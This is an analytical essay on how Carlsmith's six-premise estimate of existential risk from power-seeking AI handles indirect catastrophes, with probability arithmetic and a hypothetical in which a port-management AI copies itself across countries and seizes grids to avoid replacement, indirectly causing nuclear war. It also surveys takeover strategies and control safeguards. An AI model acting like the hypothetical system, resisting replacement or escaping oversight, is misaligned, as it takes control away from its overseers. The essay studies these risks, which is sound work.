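# Counting indirect catastrophe pathways in premise-based estimates of AI existential risk

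## The six-premise estimate and the outcomes it leaves out

An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, such as extinction, a permanent collapse of civilisation, or a bad political order that can never be removed. For more than a decade, some philosophers and computer scientists have argued that advanced artificial intelligence could cause one, and a few have tried to estimate how likely that is. One method is to divide a path to catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the probabilities. Such a premise chain covers only catastrophes that involve every step. If the chain ends with AI systems permanently taking power from humanity, it leaves out a nuclear war caused by an AI system's failed attempt to take power. Whether an estimate of AI risk should include that war, and under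 what heading, is an open question, and the answer can change the estimate considerably.

The most discussed chain comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. The chain has six premises. Carlsmith assigns a probability to each and is unusually frank about what the numbers leave out.

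### Two definitions

Carlsmith takes his definition of existential catastrophe from Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), and glosses it loosely as an event that drastically reduces the value of the paths civilisation could realistically take. Ord deliberately left open how to measure the "potential" in his definition, and Carlsmith points out problems with both obvious measures. If potential means the best future still open to us, a worldwide totalitarian regime may not have destroyed any, because it could always choose to reform itself, in the sense that Carlsmith could always choose to jump out of a window. If a catastrophe is instead any drastic fall in the expected value of the future, the regime counts, but so does learning that the universe is much smaller than astronomers thought.

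Neither Ord nor Carlsmith resolves this. It hardly matters for a takeover by AI systems, but it matters more for indirect catastrophes. Some of those end in lock-in, where a political order or set of values becomes effectively permanent, and lock-in is the case on which the two measures disagree. On the expected-value measure, an AI incident that people contained but that left the world far more dangerous might count as a catastrophe even before any war or collapse followed.

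The other term, misaligned power-seeking, means that an AI system gains or keeps power in ways its designers did not intend because of problems with its objectives. Misaligned behaviour differs from ordinary malfunction in that the system competently does something its designers did not want, like an employee who cleverly steals from the company rather than one who gives a bad presentation. Not all misaligned behaviour involves seeking power. Carlsmith imagines a system that runs an electrical grid and, during certain storms, sends electricity to only one of the two towns it should serve. People may come to serious harm, but engineers can fix the system because it has not tried to acquire more computers or stop them from switching it off. A system that copies itself to outside machines, lies about its goals or resists shutdown works against the people trying to correct it. Carlsmith thinks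 capable systems with faulty objectives would tend to behave this way because power helps with nearly any objective.

### The premises and their numbers

The premises concern what Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning and strategically aware) systems. These AI systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they model the world well enough to represent how gaining power would affect those plans. The table gives his premises in shortened form, with his 2021 credences (subjective probabilities) and the running product at each line.

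| Premise, given those above it | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and with high impact, say more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 13.5% |
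| 5. This power-seeking scales, in total, until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the six premises gives the "about 5%" that people quote from Carlsmith's report. Carlsmith treats this figure as uncertain. When he used low and high values for every premise, the result ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%, and he says his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

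Carlsmith later raised his 5% estimate. In a March 2022 talk at Harvard, published as *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, he said that he had become more worried, especially about premises 2 to 5, and now put the risk somewhere above 10%. A May 2022 note in his report gives the same figure. He did not publish new numbers for the separate premises, so the 2021 set is still the one to use in calculations. In November 2025, he wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* of a "double-digit" probability that the technology AI companies are building destroys humanity's future. That figure is not an update of the 5%, since he did not tie it to the six premises or the year 2070.

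### Between a trillion dollars and the loss of everything

Premises 4 and 5 differ in kind as well as in size, because premise 4 is about how much harm AI systems do and premise 5 is about who permanently holds power afterwards.

Premise 4's threshold of a trillion dollars in damage is fairly low. Carlsmith measures it in 2021 dollars and compares it with Hurricane Katrina, which cost about $160 billion (roughly a sixth of the threshold), the Chernobyl accident, which cost about $770 billion, and Covid-19, which by one estimate cost the United States alone $16 trillion. The damage could also come from many smaller failures of deployed systems rather than one event. A world could therefore satisfy premise 4 while seeming, to most people living in it, to have been through a few bad years.

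Premise 5 requires that nearly all humans lose power permanently, but it doesn't require a single dominant machine. Carlsmith compares this to the situation of chimpanzees, who have no say in what happens to the earth even though no single human rules it. Bankrupting a company, leaving a city without electricity for a month or blackmailing a government into concessions would fall far short of satisfying the premise.

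He gives disempowerment a 40% probability once the trillion-dollar threshold has been crossed. He thinks things look dire in any world that has got that far, but that people also respond to disasters. He finds it plausible that AI systems could steal money, seize infrastructure and manipulate people on a large scale, in increasingly severe failures, and that humans could still contain and correct them. After a bad enough incident, he can imagine recalls, new laws, international agreements and even worldwide bans on some kinds of automated system. He notes that high-profile nuclear accidents helped reduce the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States.

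Three letters make the arithmetic easier to follow. Let *H* be the probability that premises 1 to 4 all hold, *d* the probability of disempowerment given *H*, and *c* the probability that disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. (Strictly, "given *H*" means given that those four premises are true.) With the 2021 credences:

- *H* = 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 = 13.5%
- *d* = 40% and *c* = 95%
- *H* × *d* × *c* = 5.1%, the published estimate
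- *H* × *d* × (1 − *c*) = 0.3%, disempowerment that turns out not to be a catastrophe
- *H* × (1 − *d*) = 8.1%, great harm without disempowerment

On Carlsmith's own numbers, misaligned AI systems doing a trillion dollars of damage while humanity keeps at least some of its power is about 1.6 times as probable as the catastrophe he is estimating. That ratio depends only on his probabilities for premises 5 and 6. A reader who now regards premise 1 as certain, and leaves the rest unchanged, gets 7.9% for the catastrophe and 12.5% for the outcome in which humanity keeps some power. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* reports forecasts from superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). Their medians imply about a 10% chance of the trillion dollars of damage and a 0.5% chance of disempowerment, so nearly all the probability they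 give to the damage falls on outcomes without disempowerment.

It is impossible to say how the upward revision of 2022 changed the branch, since a higher *H* enlarges it and a higher *d* shrinks it. If, for illustration, premises 2 to 5 went to 90%, 55%, 75% and 50%, the probability of catastrophe would be 11.5% and that of the branch 12.1%, both higher than before.

The 8.1% adds nothing to Carlsmith's estimate, because the estimate counts only worlds where premise 5 holds. It excludes the other worlds regardless of what happens in them later, though Carlsmith does not argue that they are safe.

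In many such worlds, people will have found the misbehaving systems, shut them down and changed the rules. In some, they will have failed to do so. Carlsmith briefly considers cases in which humans cannot remove a power-seeking system, or will not accept what removing it would require, and reach a compromise in which the system keeps a limited domain and humans retain some power. He calls such a situation dire and doubts that it would last, since a system with long-term goals would still have reasons to seek more power. But as long as the compromise holds, premise 5 is false, and the case belongs to the 8.1%.

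The branch also leaves out some contained episodes, meaning cases of misaligned power-seeking that do harm but that people stop or limit short of disempowerment. An episode that does $200 billion of damage, for example, fails premise 4 and so lies outside *H*. But the dollar figure is only a rough guide to what an incident might set off. If such an episode affected military systems during a crisis, it could be more dangerous than a costlier failure in retail banking.

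### What Carlsmith says his number omits

Carlsmith writes that estimates built on his premises are lower bounds, even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI before 2070, because such a catastrophe could happen without every premise being true. To allow for this, he would raise his 5% estimate "by a percentage point or two", an adjustment he describes as especially unprincipled.

Each of his examples violates one of the early premises, but not premise 5. Somebody might deploy a dangerous system by accident, even though it did not look attractive to deploy. Researchers might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives. A system that falls short of the APS definition might seek power anyway. He does not mention indirect pathways, in which premise 5 fails but a contained episode still leads to existential catastrophe through war, collapse or lock-in.

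The extra point or two that Carlsmith adds for "power-seeking scenarios that don't strictly fit all the premises" could still cover indirect pathways, since a failed takeover that ends in nuclear war is arguably such a scenario. But in a separate footnote he excludes scenarios that do not centre on misaligned power-seeking, such as those in which AI gives the wrong people power, or in which a misaligned system causes a catastrophe without seeking power. It is unclear whether this excludes a war between two governments started by an AI system that no longer exists. Even if such a war counts, the one or two points would also have to cover the accidents, the curious researchers and the sub-APS systems, so it would be a mistake to treat the adjustment as an estimate of indirect risk.

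He also wrote in 2021 that he would feel much less worried, at least for the next half-century, if he learned that one or more of the premises were false. This is easy to accept for premise 1, because the whole scenario requires APS systems. For premise 5, it depends on why the premise is false. It would be false if no AI system ever tried to take power, but also if people had just fought off an attempt, and only the first case is obviously reassuring.

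In an appendix, Carlsmith tries a version with three premises, partly to check that the number of steps was not biasing the result, and again gets about 5%. This version also excludes contained episodes, because its last premise is that deployed systems disempower humans "at a scale that constitutes existential catastrophe". Other statements of the argument have a similar last step. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) compresses the argument into four parts, the last of which is that misaligned power-seeking leads to human disempowerment and that this is an existential catastrophe.

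### What premise 5 already includes

The estimate still covers some scenarios that involve war. Premise 5 requires that power-seeking produce a particular result, but it does not specify the means, which could include war.

An AI system might provoke a war in order to take over, a kind of strategy Carlsmith discusses directly. He lists ways a system might gain influence, including weakening human institutions by sowing confusion, conflict and mistrust, and supporting particular politicians, dictators or terrorists. Widespread destruction, including extinction, is also on the list as one way to disempower humans. If a system sets two countries against each other as a means of taking power, and then rules what remains, premise 5 is true and the 5.1% estimate already includes the case.

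The same goes for a contained episode that leads to a later takeover. Carlsmith describes misaligned systems that behave well for years after deployment because openly seeking power would be too risky. Then other misaligned systems disrupt civilisation badly enough to lower that risk, and the systems that had been waiting take power. Even if people completely contained the disruptive systems, nearly all humans end up permanently without power. Premise 5 concerns power-seeking "in aggregate", so the system that takes power need not be the one that did the early damage. A compromise in which humans share power with AI systems and gradually lose their part of it would also count.

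So the chain leaves out a catastrophe when premise 5 is false, whether or not there was war or disorder along the way. In these cases, the world has been devastated or people have established a permanent tyranny, but AI systems have not ended up in power.

### The 2070 limit

The estimate also covers only events by 2070. Carlsmith chose that date so that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see the claims confirmed or refuted, and he says that a later date would raise his numbers. For a sudden takeover, the deadline mostly just excludes systems that arrive late. It excludes more of the slower catastrophes, because they can begin before 2070 and end after it. For example, an AI incident in 2062 might be over by 2063, the war it helped to cause might come in 2071, and decades more might pass before anyone could tell that the survivors would not recover.

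The deadline also makes the 8.1% harder to interpret. Suppose humans contain a power-seeking system in 2065, but a successor system disempowers them in 2080. Premise 5 is false by the deadline, so this case falls in the branch with no disempowerment, even though it is a direct takeover that happens later. Any estimate of how much of the branch leads to catastrophe through war, collapse or lock-in has to exclude these late takeovers or use a later deadline.

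In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland argues that Carlsmith framed the problem as avoiding catastrophe when he could have framed it as reaching a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, and that this framing may push estimates down. A world that has brought an AI disaster under control and arrived at 2070 has avoided catastrophe so far, but the six premises can't be used to tell whether it has reached such a state.

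### A failed takeover and a war

An invented case shows what an indirect pathway might look like. Two of its details come from Carlsmith's footnotes, where they serve other purposes. One is that an AI system in a military conflict may lack the "return address" that nuclear deterrence depends on, so nobody would know where to retaliate. The other is that a system might make so many copies of itself that removing them would require an extreme measure, such as shutting down the internet.

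A shipping company in country A uses an APS system to run its ports and plans to replace it. Replacement would stop the system from pursuing its objectives, so it copies itself onto rented and stolen computers in dozens of countries. To make its removal expensive, it also takes over software that controls ports and electrical grids in both A and A's nuclear-armed rival, B. Freight stops, cities lose power, and losses pass a trillion dollars. Governments eventually shut down the internet and wipe the infected machines, and the last copy is gone after five weeks.

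By then B's investigators have traced the attack on their grid to servers in A. B's generals do not believe that a runaway port manager was responsible, and the two governments can barely communicate with the networks down. B puts its nuclear forces on alert, A does the same, and an early-warning system damaged during the shutdown reports a launch that never happened. The nuclear exchange kills most people in both countries and ruins harvests everywhere else. The survivors never rebuild an industrial civilisation.

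The port system was not aiming for the war and gained nothing from it, and no AI system holds power over anyone afterwards. This outcome therefore falls within the 8.1% probability that premises 1 to 4 are true and premise 5 is false. Humanity has lost its future, but the six-premise product does not count this as an existential catastrophe.

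## The case for counting only direct disempowerment

The nuclear war in the shipping example does not change Carlsmith's 5.1% estimate, and there is a good case that it shouldn't. On the narrow view, an estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI should count an existential catastrophe only when AI systems end up holding the power. People who take this view can accept that the war destroyed humanity's future and that the port system helped to cause it, but they would still classify it as a nuclear war.

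### An opponent that resists correction

The damage from a plane crash or nuclear meltdown can be terrible, but it is passive. Carlsmith observes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up and contain but, unlike a power-seeking AI system, it isn't trying to spread. Such a system might also be more intelligent than the people trying to contain it. Pathogens and computer viruses are closer comparisons than nuclear contamination, though he notes that they also lack the relevant kind of agency.

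He thinks this is why power-seeking deserves its own estimate. He finds it much harder to see how a system that doesn't seek power, like the one running the electrical grid, could threaten everyone before people corrected it.

The contrast also helps to explain why a loss of control might be permanent. An AI system that has taken power has reasons to keep it and continues to act on them. The survivors of a nuclear war may never rebuild, but no AI system would be working to stop them, so a prediction that they will fail needs a separate argument, mostly about harvests, fuel and lost skills.

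However, the port system was also an adversary, and it resisted correction for five weeks in just the way Carlsmith fears. The comparison with contamination separates power-seeking from ordinary malfunction, but not successful power-seeking from failed attempts. To separate those, the narrow view also depends on the claim that an adversary is especially dangerous because it might win. This is plausible for war and collapse, where the adversary is gone and people face physical damage and each other. It is much less plausible for lock-in, since a government that used an AI emergency to make its own rule permanent would also resist correction intelligently.

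### War has its own remedies

Carlsmith shared his draft in the forum post *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. A reader asked in the comments whether it matters who disempowers everyone, an AI system or a small group of people using AI. Carlsmith answered that misuse also worried him and that the line between the two can blur, but he saw one big practical difference, which is that misalignment makes certain kinds of technical work more relevant.

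The same reasoning supports keeping war separate. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours lists many safeguards against AI takeover in *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* (July 2025). Developers can train systems to have safer goals, monitor their written reasoning, confine them to restricted environments, plant fake credentials as traps, and keep a shutdown switch that a model cannot alter. None of this would have helped country B's generals once the last copy of the port system was gone, though a working hotline might have. A figure that combines takeovers with wars is therefore a poor guide to how much a funder should spend on alignment research, because it includes risk that hotlines could reduce.

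But preventing the first event also prevents the war, so alignment research deserves some credit for wars that never start. The narrow count leaves this out, and it can misjudge remedies as a result. Suppose one programme halves the probability that premises 1 to 4 all hold (*H*), while another halves the probability of disempowerment once they do (*d*), for example by making runaway systems easier to shut down. With Carlsmith's 2021 numbers:

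| | Catastrophe through disempowerment | Great harm without disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 5.1% | 8.1% |
| *H* halved | 2.6% | 4.1% |
| *d* halved | 2.6% | 10.8% |

The narrow count gives the two programmes the same score. They are equally good only if none of the worlds in the right-hand column later suffer an existential catastrophe. Otherwise prevention is better than containment, and the narrow count does not show the difference.

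### A claim people can dispute in pieces

In the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, one critic doubted that Carlsmith's method of multiplying six probabilities could produce much insight. Carlsmith replied that he wanted to let people agree or disagree at a fairly fine-grained level, which is harder when someone offers only an overall number or a phrase like "significant probability".

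Splitting the estimate into premises helped locate the disagreement with at least one reviewer. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* records the answers of a reviewer whose probabilities imply a 0.4% risk of catastrophe, about a thirteenth of Carlsmith's figure. The reviewer named premise 3, the difficulty of alignment, as the most important disagreement, and the probabilities are consistent with that. Carlsmith gave that premise 40% and the reviewer gave it 15%, which accounts for a factor of 2.7. Lower probabilities for premises 4, 5 and 6 together account for another factor of 2.2, and premises 1 and 2 together account for about the same.

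The claim "Power-seeking contributes to an existential catastrophe" is much harder to break into premises. Power-seeking might contribute through a market panic, a broken alliance or an election, and almost any large event contributes to whatever comes after it. Two people whose estimates differ by a factor of thirteen might never discover which step they disagree about. An estimator could write a premise chain for a single indirect pathway, such as a contained episode followed by nuclear war and a failure to recover, but would need a separate chain for each pathway and could not be sure that the list was complete.

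The narrow claim is also somewhat vague. The same reviewer found it hard to say what would count as permanent disempowerment, apart from obvious cases such as extinction or imprisonment by an AI government. One test case was the world of Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, in which computer emulations of human brains do nearly all the work. Carlsmith replied that the answer would depend on whether the emulations counted as human and, if not, on how far people had intended to hand over power. The reviewer would also have preferred to skip premise 4, because a trillion dollars of damage could mean anything from a financial crash to a costly political conflict. A broader count would have the same problems and would also require deciding what caused a war.

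A premise chain organises disagreement about its steps better than disagreement about its end point. When critics in the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* suggested that a catastrophe could happen even if some premises were false, Carlsmith looked for the missing risk in the early premises, as he does in his report. He wrote that premises 4 to 6 are "implied by basically any" scenario of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI. That is true if such a catastrophe is defined as a takeover. A reader thinking of the port system would reject that definition but would have no premise at which to record the objection.

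### Catastrophes that nobody counts

The most serious objection to the narrow view is that a catastrophe excluded from one estimate may not be counted in any other. Another comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* made a similar point. An author can lower an estimate of risk from misaligned AI by defining the category narrowly, which moves some dangers into AI risk in general. This may reassure readers even though the danger hasn't changed. The commenter asked Carlsmith to also estimate existential risk from AI of every kind and from all sources. These figures would also help readers compare people with different levels of general optimism, since readers could compare each person's estimate for power-seeking with that person's total.

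Toby Ord's estimate in *The Precipice* shows how easily scope gets lost. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe from "unaligned artificial intelligence" in the next hundred years at about 1 in 10, and his table of risks has no other line for AI. Michael Aird, a researcher who examined the table, could not tell what the 1 in 10 covers. He listed five kinds of AI catastrophe that it might include:

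- systems that are not trying to follow their operators' instructions or values
- systems that are trying to, but make catastrophic mistakes
- systems that faithfully serve malicious or power-hungry operators
- systems that follow what humanity thinks it values, when its true values are different
- systems without goals of their own that cause structural risks as a by-product, for example by destabilising nuclear strategy

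Ord writes mostly about the first kind. He also mentions a slow slide into an AI-controlled future and deliberate misuse as "other threats", but doesn't say whether his 1 in 10 estimate includes them. Aird thought the estimate might cover all the threats Ord lists, or only some of them, with the rest either negligible or substantial but missing from the table. He added that "negligible" would have to mean very small, because the table includes a risk of one in a billion.

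Depending on what it counts, the same published number could be the whole of the risk from AI or less than half of it. Aird tentatively thought that each of the first four kinds contributes substantially and that none outweighs the other three combined. If Ord's 1 in 10 covers only the first kind, then on Aird's view the four together total at least 2 in 10, ignoring overlaps.

A war after a failed takeover is hard to place even on Aird's longer list, because it begins with a system of the first kind and ends in something like the fifth. Ord estimates the risk from nuclear war separately from the risk from AI, at about 1 in 1,000. If Carlsmith's 8.1% for great harm without disempowerment is right, Ord's figure would allow only about one in eighty of those worlds to end in an existential nuclear war, even if nuclear war had no other cause. This is only a rough check, because it combines two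 people's numbers. Such wars may be that rare, but it is at least as likely that Ord was not thinking of them when he made either estimate.

### A stated scope and a total

Defenders of the narrow view can reasonably reply that a narrow figure misleads only readers who take it for something wider, so the author should say what it covers and put a total beside it. If someone gives 5% for takeover and 9% for all existential risk from AI, readers can see that four percentage points come from other pathways, and they can ask what those are.

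The total also needs a clear definition. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that published estimates of "doom" variously mean existential catastrophe, human extinction or permanent disempowerment. A total for AI may still omit the war in the shipping example if the forecaster attributes that war to two governments. Only a total for existential risk from all causes is certain to include it, which is a good reason to ask for both figures, as the commenter did.

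A total can't replace the narrow figure, though. A large survey in 2023 asked AI researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares these answers with those of an audience at Harvard, whose mean was 50.5%. The paper suggests several reasons for the gap, including a self-selected audience, changes to the question and two more years of AI progress. Without premises to compare, readers can't tell whether the two groups disagreed about takeover, misuse or war.

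Recent publications follow the advice only in part. The 2025 profile from 80,000 Hours deals with power-seeking and says that the organisation discusses other major risks from AI elsewhere. The organisation narrowed the scope deliberately. Zershaaneh, who introduced the profile to readers, explained that it replaced a 2022 article that focused mainly, but not only, on misaligned power-seeking.

Its section on the likelihood of catastrophe is less careful. The heading is about power-seeking, and the first figures match it: Carlsmith's own, those of his reviewers, which range from 0.00002% to more than 77%, and a group forecast of 1% by 2070 from superforecasters. The section then gives figures for any "extremely bad" outcome from AI and for human extinction caused by AI, which can't serve as the totals that a reader needs. Superforecasters in a separate tournament put the probability of AI-caused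 extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, which is lower than the 1% for catastrophe from power-seeking alone. Extinction is only one kind of existential catastrophe, and the two forecasts came from different groups, so subtracting the 1% from the 0.38% gives a meaningless negative number.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts how likely each of 24 risks was to cause catastrophic harm over five years. The threshold was, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which is far below existential catastrophe. Few studies describe their categories so fully, but the categories overlap. "Dangerous capabilities", which the experts gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm, covers misuse, misalignment and accidents, and an AI system that helped someone make a bioweapon would plausibly belong both there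 and under weapons. The 24 figures therefore can't be added to get an overall probability. The experts put 18 of the risks at 10% or more if current practices continue, so the sum would be at least 180%.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) comes closest to the right form, although its respondents are 241 language models, whose answers are weak evidence about the risk itself. Kauk asked each model the 2023 survey question, then asked which of four categories was the most likely primary cause. Nearly all the models chose loss of control. This gives a total probability and a most likely cause, but not the probability of that cause. If a model's total is 10% and loss of control is the most likely of four exclusive causes, its share could be anywhere from just over 2.5% to the full 10%. The question also allowed only one cause for a war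 that followed a failed takeover.

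## The case for counting every catastrophe that power-seeking sets off

On the inclusive view, the war in the shipping example belongs in an estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI, because an existential catastrophe counts if it would not have happened without misaligned power-seeking, no matter who holds power afterwards.

People already count many disasters this way. An earthquake's death toll includes those who die in fires from broken gas pipes. Carlsmith also leaves some room for the idea. He lets readers substitute their own definition of existential catastrophe, because he is concerned with events that anyone who cares about the long-term future should be extremely keen to prevent. The nuclear war is clearly such an event.

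A human decision along the way can't be enough to disqualify the war, though a defender of the narrow view might object that generals started it and the port system didn't. Carlsmith's list of ways to gain power includes paying people, making them promises, persuading them and blackmailing them, so a takeover that relied on hired and frightened humans would satisfy premise 5. The war differs from such a takeover because the port system wasn't aiming for the generals to act as they did. That matters for understanding the system's objectives, but much less for counting the ways it could have ended civilisation.

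### Adding the missing branch

The amended estimate keeps Carlsmith's first four premises and changes what comes after them. Once those premises are true, which has probability *H*, there are two possibilities:

- AI systems permanently disempower nearly all humans, with probability *d*. This is an existential catastrophe with probability *c*, so the branch contributes *d* × *c*.
- They do not, with probability 1 − *d*. An existential catastrophe follows by an indirect pathway with probability *q*, so the branch contributes (1 − *d*) × *q*.

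The branches exclude each other, so their contributions add. Multiplying the sum by *H* gives:

risk = *H* × [*d* × *c* + (1 − *d*) × *q*]

With the 2021 credences, the total is 5.1% + 8.1% × *q*. It ranges from Carlsmith's published figure, when *q* is zero, to 13.2%, when *q* is 100%. Every ten percentage points of *q* add about 0.8 points.

Nearly all the difficulty is in *q*, the probability, given *H* and no disempowerment, that an existential catastrophe happens through war, collapse or lock-in and would not have happened without the power-seeking. The last condition is easy to overlook. Suppose that worlds in this branch have a 5% chance of an existential war, and that the same worlds would have had a 2% chance if no AI system had sought power. If the power-seeking prevents no wars, *q* is 3%, which adds 0.24 points to the estimate. Using 5% would add 0.41 points, because it would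 include wars that would have happened without the power-seeking.

An estimator also can't find the 2% by looking at worlds where no episode happened. Carlsmith thinks fierce competition or military conflict could lead some people to deploy a system while knowingly accepting a risk of their own death or disempowerment. Countries in that position are also more likely to fight each other for ordinary reasons. Worlds with trillion-dollar AI incidents would therefore have more wars than other worlds even if the incidents never caused one. The right comparison is with a world that has the same rivalries and weapons but no power-seeking, which nobody will ever observe.

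Carlsmith gives an example of a contained episode that could raise *q*. It comes from his replies to Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* He imagines a rogue system that crashes the financial system and kills 50 million people with a biological weapon meant to kill everyone. Humans get it under control by turning off the whole internet and destroying many computers. Carlsmith can readily imagine a worldwide backlash afterwards, with research bans, intense international coordination, and nations threatening to bomb others that build large computing clusters.

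He sees this as a reason for some optimism, since a shock of that size would slow the development of similar systems. But threats to bomb a rival's computing clusters could also plausibly start a war. The ban could prevent one catastrophe, and its enforcement could cause another. *q* includes the second without subtracting the first.

### Low credences and missing routes

Critics of premise chains have long complained that multiplying many uncertain steps makes a catastrophe look unlikely even when it could happen in many ways. This complaint conflates two possible errors. An author may give the steps too little probability or may leave out routes that bypass one of them, and only the second error calls for adding a term to the estimate.

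Soares is mostly worried about the first error. An author who tries to sound reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will tend to give each a probability near one half, which pushes the product towards 1 in 2^*n*. That is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% is close to the geometric mean of the two, and Soares suspects that it reflects the method more than the evidence. This is usually called the multi-stage fallacy. People who commit it also tend to forget that if the first few premises of a pessimistic story come true, whatever made them true has probably made the rest more likely too.

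Carlsmith tried to guard against such effects by restating his argument positively, as a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Soares replies that this is just the same calculation inverted. In the positive version, humanity avoids the catastrophe if any one of six things goes right, so moderate probabilities push the estimated chance of survival towards 63 in 64.

He would ask what survival requires. His illustration has three requirements: at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and is competent at it. Someone who gives these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% gets a 22.5% chance of survival. The numbers are not his own estimates, but they show how much the answer depends on whether catastrophe or survival is treated as the outcome that needs every condition to hold.

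Carlsmith's reply is a good one. Some claims really are conjunctions, such as the claim that lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery, but others are not, so an author has to work out how many steps an argument actually has. The survival version works only if all three requirements are necessary. Carlsmith doubts that they are, because he sees some chance of survival with less than twenty years to prepare. Choosing a format can't settle the matter, because the two men's credences differ over how hard alignment is and how competently people would respond.

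The indirect term can add little to Soares's total. His quick estimates for the six premises are 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. Because he puts disempowerment at 95% once the earlier premises hold, the branch where humanity keeps some power has only a 3.6% probability, less than half of Carlsmith's 8.1%. Even if every world in that branch ended in an existential war, his total would rise only to about 73%.

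This follows from Soares's view that few AI systems would be capable enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but not to kill everyone. He therefore expects few contained episodes on that scale. He accepts that Carlsmith's example with 50 million deaths might change how people behave, but thinks it requires a system whose abilities fall in an improbably narrow range. Carlsmith was sympathetic and said he was considering changing premise 5 to reflect a closer link between great damage and disempowerment. Soares also gives some probability to catastrophes that break one of the premises, mostly accidental deployments and strange surprises. A reader who finds Soares persuasive should raise *H* and *d* and worry less about *q*.

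Eli Lifland's case for starting from success is more mixed. He compares the problem to a strategy board game, where players look for win conditions, or positions from which they are fairly confident of winning. For AI, that might be a world where the major developers have agreed to slow down and safe systems watch for dangerous ones. Lifland thinks a chain of premises ending in catastrophe leads readers to ask whether some particular system will take over, when they should also ask whether the world will ever reach a point where nobody deploys a system that could. With many developers working over many years, reaching that point is much harder than keeping one particular system from taking over, which is a reason to raise the credences for the existing premises.

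The board-game comparison also supports something like an indirect term, since a world that has only contained a rogue system may be far from a winning position. But that standard covers far more than power-seeking. Carlsmith objected that a full account of winning would have to include misuse of well-behaved AI systems, dangers unrelated to AI, and futures that are merely mediocre. Lifland agreed that non-AI risks were outside the project but still wanted to know which states would be stable enough to avoid obvious catastrophes. His probability for any catastrophe involving AI is somewhat higher than the product of his probabilities for the six premises, though he does not say how much of the difference comes from failed takeovers.

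Alex Lawsen's *ai x risk approximately ordered by embarrassment* (2023) covers routes to AI disaster that forecasts may miss, ranked by how foolish humanity would look for allowing them. Lawsen says Carlsmith's report may miss important dangers because it breaks one story of failure into conditions that must all hold. The scenarios range from terrorists using a model's scientific knowledge to a system that improves itself too fast for anyone to keep up.

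In the scenario closest to an indirect pathway, people have come to depend on AI systems that work very well in ordinary conditions. Then a pandemic, war or earthquake happens. Some systems meet conditions unlike any in their training and start behaving badly, which creates strange conditions for the others. Human overseers are distracted or injured, or have too much to check at once. Lawsen says this is essentially a catastrophe from a disaster other than AI takeover. Recovery would be harder than after a simple loss of technology, because the systems would still be competently doing the wrong things and reporting that all was well.

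This supports the view that AI systems can help to destroy civilisation without ending up in charge of it. As described, it doesn't count towards *q*, because the disaster comes first and the systems need not be seeking power. A variant later in the post fits better. In it, systems that had appeared safe in testing resist being shut down when the shock comes. If people eventually stop them but civilisation never recovers, and it would have recovered from the shock alone, the catastrophe belongs in the indirect term. In another scenario, a chatbot that imitates an angry human carries out cyberattacks, blackmail and election interference until society goes "totally off the rails". That catastrophe would also belong in the indirect term if the chatbot was seeking power.

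Lawsen's other scenarios mostly belong elsewhere. The terrorist attack is misuse, and the self-improving system that takes over is already in Carlsmith's chain. Lawsen also uses a different bar for existential catastrophe, which includes events that could plausibly kill at least 90% of people, whether or not the survivors recover. Lawsen gives no probabilities, and the scenarios overlap, so adding them up would not give *q*. The post is still the best support of the three for an indirect term, because it describes routes to catastrophe that higher credences for Carlsmith's premises would not cover.

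### Episodes below a trillion dollars

The amended formula still begins with *H*, so it leaves out episodes that do less than a trillion dollars of damage, even those that disrupt military systems in a crisis. These episodes need a term of their own. Let *s* be the probability that misaligned power-seeking does some harm but that its direct damage stays below a trillion dollars, and let *r* be the probability that an existential catastrophe then follows by an indirect pathway because of it. The inclusive estimate becomes:

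risk = *H* × [*d* × *c* + (1 − *d*) × *q*] + *s* × *r*

Carlsmith's numbers imply a 7.3% probability (20.8% × 35%) that premises 1 to 3 hold and premise 4 fails. Many of those worlds would still contain smaller episodes of power-seeking. Carlsmith doubts premise 4 partly because he expects plenty of warning shots, in which people notice and correct power-seeking by weaker systems, and thinks people might respond well enough to avoid anything worse. But *s* could be higher than 7.3%, because such episodes could also happen if premise 3 is false. Even if safe systems are easy to build, a careless company could still deploy an unsafe one.

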